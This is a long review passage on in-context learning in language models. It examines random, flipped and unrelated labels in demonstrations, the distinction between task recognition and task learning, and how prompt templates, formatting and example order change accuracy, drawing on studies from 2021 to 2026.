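The losses in the third step may also be small because some models did no better than chance even with correct demonstrations, so wrong ones could hardly lower their accuracy. Min and colleagues note that with direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were no better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets, and they give these results less weight in the rest of their analysis.

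### When correct answers matter

Averages over many datasets conceal large differences between them. Min and colleagues themselves report a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on the financial news. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets one by one, using GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. For each dataset they fitted a straight line to accuracy $y$ against the percentage $s$ of demonstrations with correct labels:

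$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the dataset's sensitivity. Across all 17 datasets it was about 0.31 with direct scoring, so accuracy fell by roughly a third of a point for each point drop in label correctness. The slope reached 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between demonstrations with all-correct and all-wrong labels. On a few datasets the slope was slightly negative.

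A second measure asks how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

If a model scores 50 without demonstrations, 80 with correctly labeled ones and 74 with randomly labeled ones, random labels lose 6 of the 30 points gained, a ratio of 0.2. Yoo and colleagues think the large gain from adding any demonstrations had made the effect of the labels look smaller than it was.

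Their results support the suspicion about guessing. Where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models could barely do the task even with correct demonstrations. Sensitivity was also lower with channel scoring, with wordier templates, and after calibration, which corrects for the probability a model gives a label regardless of the input. More demonstrations raised sensitivity. Min and colleagues' main analysis of classification used channel scoring, which probably explains some of the disagreement between the two papers.

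Random labels do part of their damage by changing how often each label appears in the prompt, which is separate from breaking the mapping. Most posts in a hate speech dataset are harmless, so assigning labels at random makes "hate" far more common in the prompt than in the dataset. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in the true proportions instead, the drop in performance shrank by about a third, from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J and from 1.9 to 1.3 for MetaICL, both with channel scoring. For datasets with very uneven label proportions, Yoo and colleagues used demonstrations with equal numbers of each label. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so the proportions explain only some of the effect.

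### Probabilities that accuracy does not show

If random labels lower the probability the model gives a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.6, the answer still counts as correct, so accuracy doesn't show the effect. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. In this example, the logarithm falls from $\ln 0.95 = -0.05$ to $\ln 0.6 = -0.51$.

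Kossen and colleagues tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks. A model computes next-token probabilities at every position in its input, so a single run over a long prompt gives its prediction for each demonstration based on the ones before it. They used these predictions to measure performance from zero demonstrations up to as many as the context window held, averaged over 500 random selections of demonstrations.

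Random labels lowered the log probability of the correct answer in almost every case where correct labels let the model do better than guessing. For Llama 2 70B it fell on all nine tasks, by amounts ranging from 0.04 on a paraphrase test to 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. On film reviews, the correct answer was typically about 1.7 times as probable after correctly labelled demonstrations as after randomly labelled ones ($e^{0.51} \approx 1.7$). The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Among the Falcon models, only the 40-billion-weight base model had a sizeable drop in log probability on the same reviews. In some of the smaller Falcon models, the log probability improved even with random labels, and Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the task.

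They offer four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect from random labels. The first two are the missing probabilities and the models near chance. The third is that only GPT-3 had more than 20 billion weights, while in their own tests larger models reacted more strongly. This point is less settled, because Yoo and colleagues had seen sensitivity rise with size only up to about 6 billion weights and then level off. The fourth is that the earlier study used 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more harm as they accumulate. Min and colleagues had varied the number of demonstrations for two of their models without seeing the gap between correct and random labels widen, but they did not track probabilities or fill the whole context window.

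A model might already know all of these tasks. Kossen and colleagues tested whether a model can use a mapping it cannot have met in training, using a dataset made from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had to say who wrote each message. It may have learned in training that people differ in style, but only the demonstrations could show which style belonged to which person. All the Llama 2 models did better than chance, and accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. Of all the models tried, only the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B failed. This contradicts the fourth step as a general claim about language models. It leaves open how much of the mapping a model uses when the task is familiar, since its answers can then depend mostly on the prior.

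The models gave some demonstrations more weight than others. In one test, half of the demonstrations in a prompt followed the ordinary mapping and half followed the reverse, with the order varied. Predictions tended to follow whichever mapping came last.

### Random labels in newer models

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the label experiment on seven newer models of about a billion weights each, using the 16 classification datasets from Min and colleagues. Three were ordinary transformers, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. Two were state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it, and two combined both designs. In all seven, performance varied considerably with the share of correct labels, which Wang and colleagues say contradicts the 2022 result. When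 none or a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made the models worse. When three quarters were correct, adding them helped five of the seven. Two models, Zamba2 and Mamba2, gained almost nothing from correct demonstrations but lost a great deal from wrong ones. They evidently used the labels, though comparing correct demonstrations with none would hardly have shown it. All seven models are small. The study also used direct scoring, so it doesn't repeat the channel results.

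The latest evidence comes from decision models, commercial systems that estimate how likely each of several given options is for a particular text. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested the decision model Jev and several competitors. For each text, he retrieved the most similar labelled examples from a pool and added them to the request. When 30% of the pool had wrong labels chosen at random, Jev lost 3.9 points. When the wrong labels came from similar categories, Jev lost 7.0 points and six other models lost 12.6 on average. Wrong labels also hurt an OpenAI chat model, gpt-6-luna, on the one dataset he tested it on.

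He then took texts whose retrieved examples were all correct and spoiled up to three of them in different ways. The score fell 13.1 points less when he deleted examples than when he gave them wrong labels. It fell 13.2 points more when the wrong labels were all the same than when each was different. That fits the argument about random labels above, since errors that agree all support the same wrong answer, and scattered errors don't. In another test, on easy texts, changing one label out of three lowered the score by 2.9 points, changing two lowered it by 11.4, and changing all three lowered it by 38.2.

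These losses are much larger than those of 2022, and the age of the models is probably not the only reason. The request already includes the options, so the examples add less information about the range of answers. The examples are also unusually similar to the text the model has to label. When a bank customer's question closely resembles three examples with the same label, that label nearly gives the model the answer.

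In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had instruction-tuned models sort political texts into categories, with a written definition of each category. Adding the labelled examples most similar to each text raised Mistral 7B's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.40 to 0.55 on sentences from party platforms, and from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. They then assigned each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model. This recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement on these two tasks. Randomly chosen demonstrations lowered the score in every comparison. When the researchers kept the retrieved texts fixed but swapped two labels, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", predictions moved to the swapped label. The model was using the pairing of texts and labels, though perhaps only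 by copying labels from the closest examples, which is much simpler than working out a general rule.

### How the range of answers constrains the model

One recent study supports Min and colleagues more than these do. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take recorded speech as input, and shuffled the answers so that each recording was paired with another's answer. The models kept to the required format just as well as before. Shuffling did little harm to emotion recognition, which had four possible answers, or to another task with two, but it clearly made transcription worse. Min and colleagues had left out such open-ended tasks because it was hard to break the pairing without also changing the kind of answer. Shuffling avoids this problem because every transcript in the prompt is still a real transcript. When only a few answers are possible, the model seems to get most of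 what it needs from seeing them listed.

Models can also miss the right answer when the demonstrations don't include it. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of up to 8 billion weights eight short descriptions, each with an animal as the answer. When all eight answers were "cat", the models chose "dog" for a description of a dog at most 12% of the time. When half the answers were "cat" and half were "dog", they did so 51 to 86% of the time. The models may have been following the evidence in the first case, because "always answer cat" fits all eight demonstrations.

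That explanation doesn't cover a second version, in which the answers were a mixture of five meaningless words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". No single answer fits those demonstrations, and they give no evidence against "dog". Yet the four models tested put 42 to 67% of their probability on the five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the answers it has seen as the complete list of permitted ones and retrieves from that list. He regards this as evidence against the view that the model infers a likely task. That second conclusion seems too strong, since a model could also infer the task "reply with one of these odd words". The finding helps explain why random English words hurt performance so much with direct scoring in 2022. The models had to rank the real answers after the prompt had made all of them improbable.

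A single exception among the examples can make a large difference. Qwen3 8B recognised none of the dogs when all eight example answers were "cat", but 42% of them when one answer was "dog".

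## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations or only recognises one it already knows. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) use "task recognition" for identifying a task familiar from training and "task learning" for learning a mapping that training did not supply.

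Their definition of task recognition treats the demonstrations as two separate lists. From a list of film reviews and a list made up of "positive" and "negative", a model can work out that the task is sentiment and then answer from its prior. In symbols, a model that only recognises the task satisfies

$$P\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}\big) = P\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{k}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{k}\big)$$

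The left side depends on which answer goes with which input, while the right side depends only on the inputs and the answers. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the answers among the demonstrations would not change the model's predictions. Task learning depends on the pairing, so shuffling would remove the information it needs.

An ordinary benchmark can't distinguish recognising a known task from learning a new one, because its demonstrations have correct labels and use the words in their usual sense. A model that relies on its prior will label a glowing review "positive", and so will a model that relies on the demonstrations. To tell them apart, researchers need prompts in which the prior and the demonstrated mapping lead to different answers.

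### One prompt with three sets of labels

The table shows one sentiment prompt with three sets of answer labels. The last two rows give the expected answers from a model that uses only its prior and from one that follows the mapping.

| Review | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive | negative | foo |
| I checked my watch every five minutes. | negative | positive | bar |
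| The cast is superb. | positive | negative | foo |
| Nothing in the plot makes sense. | negative | positive | bar |
| I left the cinema smiling. | (to answer) | (to answer) | (to answer) |
| *Answer from the prior alone* | positive | positive | a guess |
| *Answer from the mapping* | positive | negative | foo |

When labels are flipped, researchers usually still score answers against the true sentiment. A model that relies on its prior therefore keeps its accuracy, while one that follows the examples scores below 50%, or 0% if it follows them perfectly. A score near 50% can mean either that the prior and the examples cancel out or that the model is answering almost at random. With unrelated labels, a model can beat 50% only by using the examples, because nothing else in the prompt connects "foo" with good reviews.

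When a prompt has equally many reviews of each kind, flipping the labels changes nothing in the lists of reviews and labels but their order. A model that satisfied Pan and colleagues' equation exactly would therefore score the same with flipped labels as with ordinary ones, so any drop means that the pairing of reviews with labels had some effect.

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and unrelated labels, but not flipped ones, on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. The unrelated labels were numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned in every prompt because even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative". With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same for larger models and with more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With numbers as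 labels, extra demonstrations helped small models little but steadily improved large ones, and after 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with the correct labels. This improvement was much more gradual on tests of whether one sentence implies another than on sentiment classification.

They concluded that even small models can recognise tasks, and that task learning emerges with larger models and more examples. The results with unrelated labels support this quite well. The flat line for random labels is weaker evidence, because random labels would leave a model with only its prior even if it used every example.

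### Flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels are the harder test, and the best-known experiment with them is in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023). The paper tests five model families (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google) on seven tasks, including film reviews, hate speech and duplicate questions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, and each score is based on 100 test inputs per dataset. The flipped-label test left out one task, sorting questions into six types, because it has more than two classes.

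When every label in the examples was flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It evidently followed the examples on most inputs, since a model that reversed all its usual answers would have scored 9.7%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of small models hardly changed and often stayed above 50%.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale, but only some of their evidence isolates the effect of size. They counted davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, as "small" because flipped labels only brought its accuracy down to about chance. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. The three PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, are better evidence because they had the same training data and differed only in size. The contrast between davinci and text-davinci-002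 suggests that training also matters a great deal.

One exception was the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where flipping the labels lowered every model's accuracy, even the smallest's. Wei and colleagues could not explain why. Perhaps the prior is weaker for this task, since people write "positive" next to praise far more often than they write "subjective" next to an opinion.

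The unrelated labels were "foo" and "bar". Large models were almost as accurate with these as with ordinary labels, but small models were much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the two smaller PaLM models scored around chance and the largest scored well above it. Models almost always followed "foo" and "bar" more accurately than flipped labels. For text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, the difference on film reviews was 74 points. Both prompts show equally clearly which reviews go together, so the difference must come from the meaning of the label words.

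### Small models and a rate that has to be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using eight tasks and up to eight demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified short film reviews with 92.5% accuracy after eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 47.4% after eight with inverted labels. After the inverted demonstrations, its answers matched the inverted labels on 52.6% of the short reviews and 51.6% of a set of longer ones.

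The study's conclusion is that models of this size cannot learn inverted labels from a prompt. It relies mainly on a measure called the semantic override rate, which came out at exactly zero for every model and every task. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y^*(x)$ the true label and $\tilde{y}(x)$ the label that the inverted examples call for, the rate is

$$P\big(f(x) = y^*(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = \tilde{y}(x)\big)$$

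On a two-way task, $\tilde{y}(x)$ is always the opposite of $y^*(x)$, so no answer can equal both, and the rate is zero whether a model ignores the examples, follows them perfectly or guesses at random. On tasks with three or four labels, Krishna Kumar moved each label one place round a cycle, so that "world" became "sports" and "sports" became "business". The two labels still never coincide, so the rate is again zero by definition and doesn't measure anything about the models. The finding that models follow inverted examples only by losing accuracy is also true by definition on a two-way task, because the two percentages have to add up to 100, as 47.4 and 52.6 do.

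The share of answers that match the inverted labels varies a lot. On short film reviews, the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.4% after two demonstrations to 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight, at which point it gave the inverted answer 62.6% of the time. There is no sign that the decline had finished. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, gave the inverted answer 64.1% of the time on hate speech, but Gemma 3 4B still labelled 81.6% of the short reviews by their true sentiment.

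Eight examples are few for this purpose. A learner that assumes that one label in ten is wrong, like the one in the argument about random labels, would need seven flipped demonstrations to overcome a prior of a million to one in favour of the words' ordinary meaning ($9^7 \approx 4.8$ million). Wei and colleagues gave their models 32 examples. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which supports the ordinary meaning and so contradicts the examples.

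The tasks with more labels better support Krishna Kumar's view. On news topics with the four labels shifted, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Even this result is partly due to a shortage of examples. If eight articles are drawn at random from four equally common topics, there is a 38% chance that at least one topic is missing, and then the prompt doesn't show that topic's new label.

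A more precise measurement suggests that small models respond to flipped labels more than their accuracy shows. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested four sizes of the Qwen3 base model with twelve demonstrations of simple distinctions, such as animals against food. They measured the margin $M$, which is the log probability of the answer that the demonstrations support minus that of the other answer. With ordinary labels the demonstrations and the word meanings favour the same answer, and with flipped labels they favour opposite ones. Adding and subtracting the two margins therefore separates the two influences:

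$$R = \frac{M_{\text{ordinary}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{ordinary}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

| Weights | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, flipped labels | $R$, from the demonstrations | $P$, from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

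If the pairs had not affected the smallest model, its margin with flipped labels would have been −2.18. It was almost exactly zero, because the demonstrations and the word meanings had about equal influence and cancelled out. Both influences grow with model size, but that of the demonstrations grows faster. At 8 billion weights, the model typically gives the flipped label nearly three times the probability of the ordinary one ($e^{1.05} \approx 2.9$). Wei and colleagues saw the same trend in much larger models. Most of their tasks were harder and their models are several years older, so the crossover comes at different model sizes in the two studies.

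Liu found that accuracy collapsed after eight identical labels, and three base models lost between 84 and 100 points on sentiment. This also makes it hard to believe that small models ignore the labels in a prompt, though being swayed by a repeated label is cruder than following a mapping from inputs to labels.

### Why instruction tuning helped with one test and hindered the other

Google made Flan-PaLM by fine-tuning PaLM on many tasks phrased as instructions, some of them with demonstrations. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels in the demonstrations were replaced with words like "foo" and "bar". The smallest version gained the most, beating PaLM 8B by 9.6 points and nearly matching PaLM 62B. When the labels were flipped, Flan-PaLM followed the demonstrations less well than PaLM did. Even with every label flipped, no Flan-PaLM model scored below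 chance on the correct labels.

The tuning data are a plausible explanation for these results. Examples with demonstrations gave the model practice in reading an answer off a list of pairs. Their answers were also ordinary words used in their ordinary sense, so the same training strengthened the link between praise and "positive". "Foo" and "bar" have no such link, so only the practice matters. When the labels are flipped, the stronger link favours the opposite answer to the one the demonstrations indicate, and in Flan-PaLM the link had the larger effect. Wei and colleagues did not vary the tuning data to test this explanation.

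Instruction tuning does not always make a model less inclined to follow flipped labels. Text-davinci-002, which followed them so well, is instruction-tuned. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3 on this point because they could not tell whether the two differed only in tuning. In Gao and Gao's measurements, training Qwen3 4B to follow instructions raised the influence of the demonstrations from 2.87 to 7.30 and that of word meaning from 2.52 to 6.75. The demonstrations' lead grew slightly, so this model did not become less inclined to follow flipped labels. Llama 3.1 8B is closer to the older result. In Krishna Kumar's tables, its base version followed flipped labels more often than its instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-way tasks.

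### Tasks that fit neither category

Pan and colleagues' distinction combines two separate questions. One is whether the model needs the pairs or could do the task with only the two lists. The other is whether it already knew the mapping. The table gives a task for each combination of answers.

| | Mapping known from training | Mapping probably new |
|---|---|---|
| **The two lists are enough** | reviews marked "positive" or "negative" | English words with their French translations spelled backwards |
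| **The pairs are necessary** | numbers marked "yes" if they are even | messages marked with which of two strangers wrote them |

Film reviews are a clear case of recognition, and the strangers' messages are a clear case of learning. The even numbers fall in between. Any model has already learned what an even number is, but numbers paired with yes or no would look much the same if the rule were "greater than fifty". The model has to use the pairs to choose between rules it already has.

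The backwards French words are the hard case. A model trained on web text knows how to translate "milk" and has seen words spelled backwards, but it has probably seldom met the two together. Nobody has to teach it either rule. What the prompt supplies is the combination:

```
milk = tial
window = ertênef
key = élc
cheese =
```

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, gave Llama 3 8B tasks of this kind, with translations or opposites spelled backwards. The model tended to spell the new input itself backwards, which here would give "eseehc" instead of "egamorf". The examples rule that answer out, since they don't pair "milk" with "klim". The researchers explain that plain reversal is the more common of the two tasks, so the model fell back on the nearest task it knew. Flipped labels can also be seen as a combination, of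 judging sentiment and giving the opposite answer, and larger models evidently manage it.

Wang and colleagues go further and doubt that success with "foo" and "bar" shows task learning. A model could find the demonstration most similar to the new review and copy its label. It would need to have learned in training which reviews are alike, and the prompt would supply only the names of the two groups. To test this, they trained small transformers on artificial number tasks. The transformers could handle labels they had never seen if their training had included enough different labels. But the transformers failed when the rule that determined the labels changed from a linear function to a quadratic one, even though the right label appeared in the prompt. Llama 3 8B did little better than the 10% expected from guessing when a random linear rule assigned word vectors to ten labels. It did far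 better when the prompt had already shown the same input with its answer.

Two further experiments by Wei and colleagues support different conclusions. When they replaced every word in the reviews with another random word, even the largest models could no longer sort them into "foo" and "bar" on nearly every dataset, so the models had needed the ordinary meaning of the inputs. But Codex's largest model, code-davinci-002, could also sort lists of 16 random whole numbers by whether a hidden weighted sum exceeded a threshold, beating guessing by 19 points. It could not have learned those particular weights in training. It still did worse than a standard statistical classifier, and it may have succeeded partly by copying from similar lists.

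Sorting by a weighted sum is a familiar kind of rule, so the model may only have recognised the kind and filled in the details. Pan and colleagues themselves allow that task learning might be "an advanced form" of recognition.

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, show how one process could produce both effects. They assume that the tasks in training come in groups and that the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A simple version has two groups of straight lines through the origin, some with slopes around +1 and others with slopes around −1. The prompt shows noisy points from a new line with a slope of 0.6. The update changes the probability of each group, which amounts to recognition. It also shifts the estimated slope within a group, which amounts to learning. Suppose that slopes within a group have a variance of 0.1, that the noise has a variance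 of 1, that every input is 1 and that the answers average 0.6. After $k$ examples, the estimate within the +1 group is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{10 + 0.6k}{10 + k}$$

Recognition is nearly complete after five examples, before much learning has taken place. The +1 group is by then about 55 times as probable as the other, but the slope estimate is still 0.87, closer to the group's typical slope than to the true one. After 100 examples, the estimate is 0.64.

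This account also predicts that random labels do more harm as they accumulate, because a model that has identified the right group eventually starts to fit the wrong answers. Lin and Lee observed this in models including Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. Their result agrees with what Kossen and colleagues found for probabilities.

There is some evidence that recognition and learning nevertheless depend on different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one set of attention heads made recognition collapse, while removing another mainly lowered accuracy. Recognition there means something narrower, close to knowing which labels are possible answers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models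 with stronger competition made worse use of examples. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a similar tension theoretically. Training data with more extreme tasks make it easier to select the right task but, when data are limited, harder to generalise to unseen ones.

Two categories therefore seem too few. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, distinguish identifying a familiar routine, composing known relations and teaching an unfamiliar rule, so combinations get their own category. The boundaries between these categories depend on what the training data contained. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) accordingly treats the relation between a new task and the training tasks as a subject of study in itself. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so calling a task "new"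 is usually a judgement about what that data is likely to have contained.

### New rules for the models of 2026

One way around this is to invent the rules. CL-Bench, a set of tests based on long documents, includes programming languages with made-up syntax and complete legal systems for fictional countries. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the documents, so the answers must come from them. But a fictional legal system still has courts and contracts, so a model that applies one is combining familiar parts, as with the backwards French.

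*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) applies the idea behind flipped labels to current frontier models acting as agents. Each of its 160 tasks, on a computer or with a simulated robot, comes with three rules that require different behaviour in the same situation, so an agent that acts from habit can satisfy at most one. In one task, each rule requires the same notification in a different letter case. The agent receives the rule as text or as a video of a person applying it, and the video never states the rule. Without any rule, none of the three models tested succeeded on more than 8% of a subset of 54 tasks. With a video, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82% of the computer tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 77%, but neither succeeded on more than 28% of the robot tasks.

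On 37 computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 49%, 49% and 76% of the time under the three separate rules, but it completed only 38% of the tasks under every rule. The prior may be part of the reason, since some of the rules depart further than others from what the goal alone would suggest. But when Liu and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the rule before the agent acted, Astra chose correctly 97% of the time on the computer tasks and then completed only 58% of them. The models in *Beyond Prediction*, by contrast, applied rules better than they could write them down, though writing a rule is much harder than choosing one from a list.

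Demonstrations can also help a model set aside a prior that is wrong for the case at hand. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that read images, using pictures that contradict what the models learned in training. When asked to count things in these pictures, the models at first gave many of the correct answers a probability near zero. After 16 demonstrations, that probability had risen greatly, while it barely changed for ordinary pictures. The demonstrations did not have to teach a new mapping, because the correct answer was always visible in the picture.

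Liu and colleagues also checked whether their agents had learned a rule from the video or just copied the actions it showed. On 13 computer tasks, the four weaker models succeeded 85% of the time when the test repeated the situation in the video exactly, but 46% of the time in a new situation with the same rule. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 13 tasks in the original situation, and on 12 and 11 respectively in the new one.

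## How field names, layout and order change the results

Every demonstration reaches the model inside a template, a fixed layout of field names, separators and line breaks. Sometimes the template largely determines which task the model performs. GPT-3's developers found a clear case in LAMBADA, a test in which the model reads a passage and must supply its last word. A base model that simply continues the passage has no indication that exactly one word is missing, so it divides its probability between the right word and other words that would carry the sentence further. Earlier researchers had partly solved this problem by banning words that typically keep a sentence going.

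The developers turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises in this style:

```
Ruth lent Sam her umbrella. When the rain stopped, Sam gave back the ____. → umbrella
Omar carried his cello up the stairs. At the top he sat down to tune the ____. →
```

The full stop after the blank shows that the sentence ends there, and the word after the arrow shows that the answer is a single word. With several demonstrations in this layout, GPT-3 supplied the right word 86.4% of the time, compared with 76.2% zero-shot and 72.5% with one demonstration. The zero-shot prompts used a different layout, so the ten-point gain over zero-shot comes from the layout and the demonstrations together.

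The blank didn't help without enough demonstrations. Models of every size did worse with one demonstration than with none, and the developers suggest that they may need several to recognise the pattern. Even with several, the blank lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. The plain passage is probably the better prompt for a model that can't use the blank, because the model was trained to continue text.

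### Field names that change the task

A human reader would also answer differently without the blank, so the blank is part of the specification. So are "French:" and "English:" in a list of sentence pairs, for the same reason. But a reader would ignore a change from "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:" or from a colon to a dash. If an edit like that changes a model's answers, the cause is the model, because the task hasn't changed. Some edits fall in between. The field names "Student:" and "Teacher:" make a pair look like part of a lesson, in which the teacher might correct the student's sentence instead of classifying it.

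Wei and colleagues compared that template with five others, using unrelated labels. The table shows how a film review labelled "foo" looks in each template, with `\n` for a line break.

| Template | The same demonstration in each layout |
|---|---|
| Input/Output | `Input: A warm and funny film \n Output: foo` |
| Arrow | `A warm and funny film->foo` |
| Comma | `A warm and funny film, foo` |
| Question/Answer | `Question: A warm and funny film \n Answer: foo` |
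| Student/Teacher | `Student: A warm and funny film \n Teacher: foo` |
| Q/A | `Q: A warm and funny film \n A: foo` |

They tested only code-davinci-002 this way. Its mean accuracy over all the tasks ranged from 77.9% with the worst template to 87.7% with the best, with an average of 84.2%. They concluded that no format is significantly better than any other.

If "significantly" has its statistical meaning, the numbers point the other way. Wei and colleagues report no significance test, but a rough one is easy to do. Seven tasks with 100 inputs each give about 700 answers per template, and the standard error of the difference between the best and the worst is then

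$$\sqrt{\frac{0.779 \times 0.221}{700} + \frac{0.877 \times 0.123}{700}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2 points. The observed difference of 9.8 points is nearly five times as large. Picking the two extremes out of six exaggerates the gap a little, but not by that much. In practical terms, the worst template produced 22 errors per hundred answers and the best produced 12. The other four averaged about 84.9%, so the worst template stands further from the rest than the best one does.

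The experiment does support the weaker conclusion that the model picked up the mapping with all six layouts, including the two without field names.

Field names that describe the task had a different effect. On three datasets, Wei and colleagues replaced "Input:" and "Output:" with names such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", while keeping the unrelated labels. The smallest Codex model did worse on all three, the largest hardly changed, and the middle one's results varied. Wei and colleagues suggest that descriptive names push small models back towards their prior. "Sentiment:" makes "positive" a likely next word, but here the right answer was "foo". With ordinary labels, the same field name would presumably help for the same reason.

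### Colons, spaces and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied formatting changes that a reader would ignore. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts from a task's original one. The rules keep the field names but vary their capitalization, the separator after each name, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options, as in "(A)", "[A]" or "i.". They applied the rules to 53 tasks, all classification or multiple choice, and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. For each task they drew ten layouts at random and measured the spread, the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst.

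The median spread was 7.5 points across several Llama 2 and Falcon models with one or five demonstrations. The spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting for a fifth of the tasks. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. Larger models, instruction tuning and more demonstrations did not remove the effect.

A spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so chance alone makes it larger than zero. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of one score is about 1.45 points, and ten independent scores would have a spread of about 4.5 points. All the layouts used the same questions, which reduces the contribution of chance. Chance could still explain part of the median spread, but it is unlikely to explain a spread of 15 points. The spread also grows with the number of layouts. With 320 layouts and one demonstration, the median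 spread was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B.

Some of the largest changes came from a single edit:

| Original layout | Edited layout | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `passage:{}\n answer:{}` | `passage {}\n answer {}` | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | `Passage:: {} Answer:: {}` | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | `comment: {} answer: {}` | 61.4% | 71.4% |

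Sclar and colleagues picked these as striking cases. The task in the top row has four possible answers, so 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can only score that low if it systematically picks wrong answers, for instance by giving nearly every passage the same label, one that is rarely correct.

The results don't support general advice about layout. Capitalization alone rarely predicted accuracy. The choice of separator strongly affected accuracy in 22% of tasks and the numbering style in 10%, but these effects depended on the rest of the layout. Sclar and colleagues also tested chains of three layouts, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain in about a third of cases, the same proportion as for three numbers in random order. The effect of one edit is therefore little help in choosing the next.

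A layout that works well for one model is also only slightly more likely than chance to work well for another. When one layout beat another with Llama 2 7B, it did so with Llama 2 13B 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes it risky to compare models using a single layout. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other led by at least 2 points with a different layout 14% of the time.

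### The order of the demonstrations

The order of the examples can also change accuracy, even though for most tasks it carries no information. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Accuracy was above 85% with some orders and about 50%, the level of guessing, with others. More demonstrations raised accuracy, but the differences between orders remained large.

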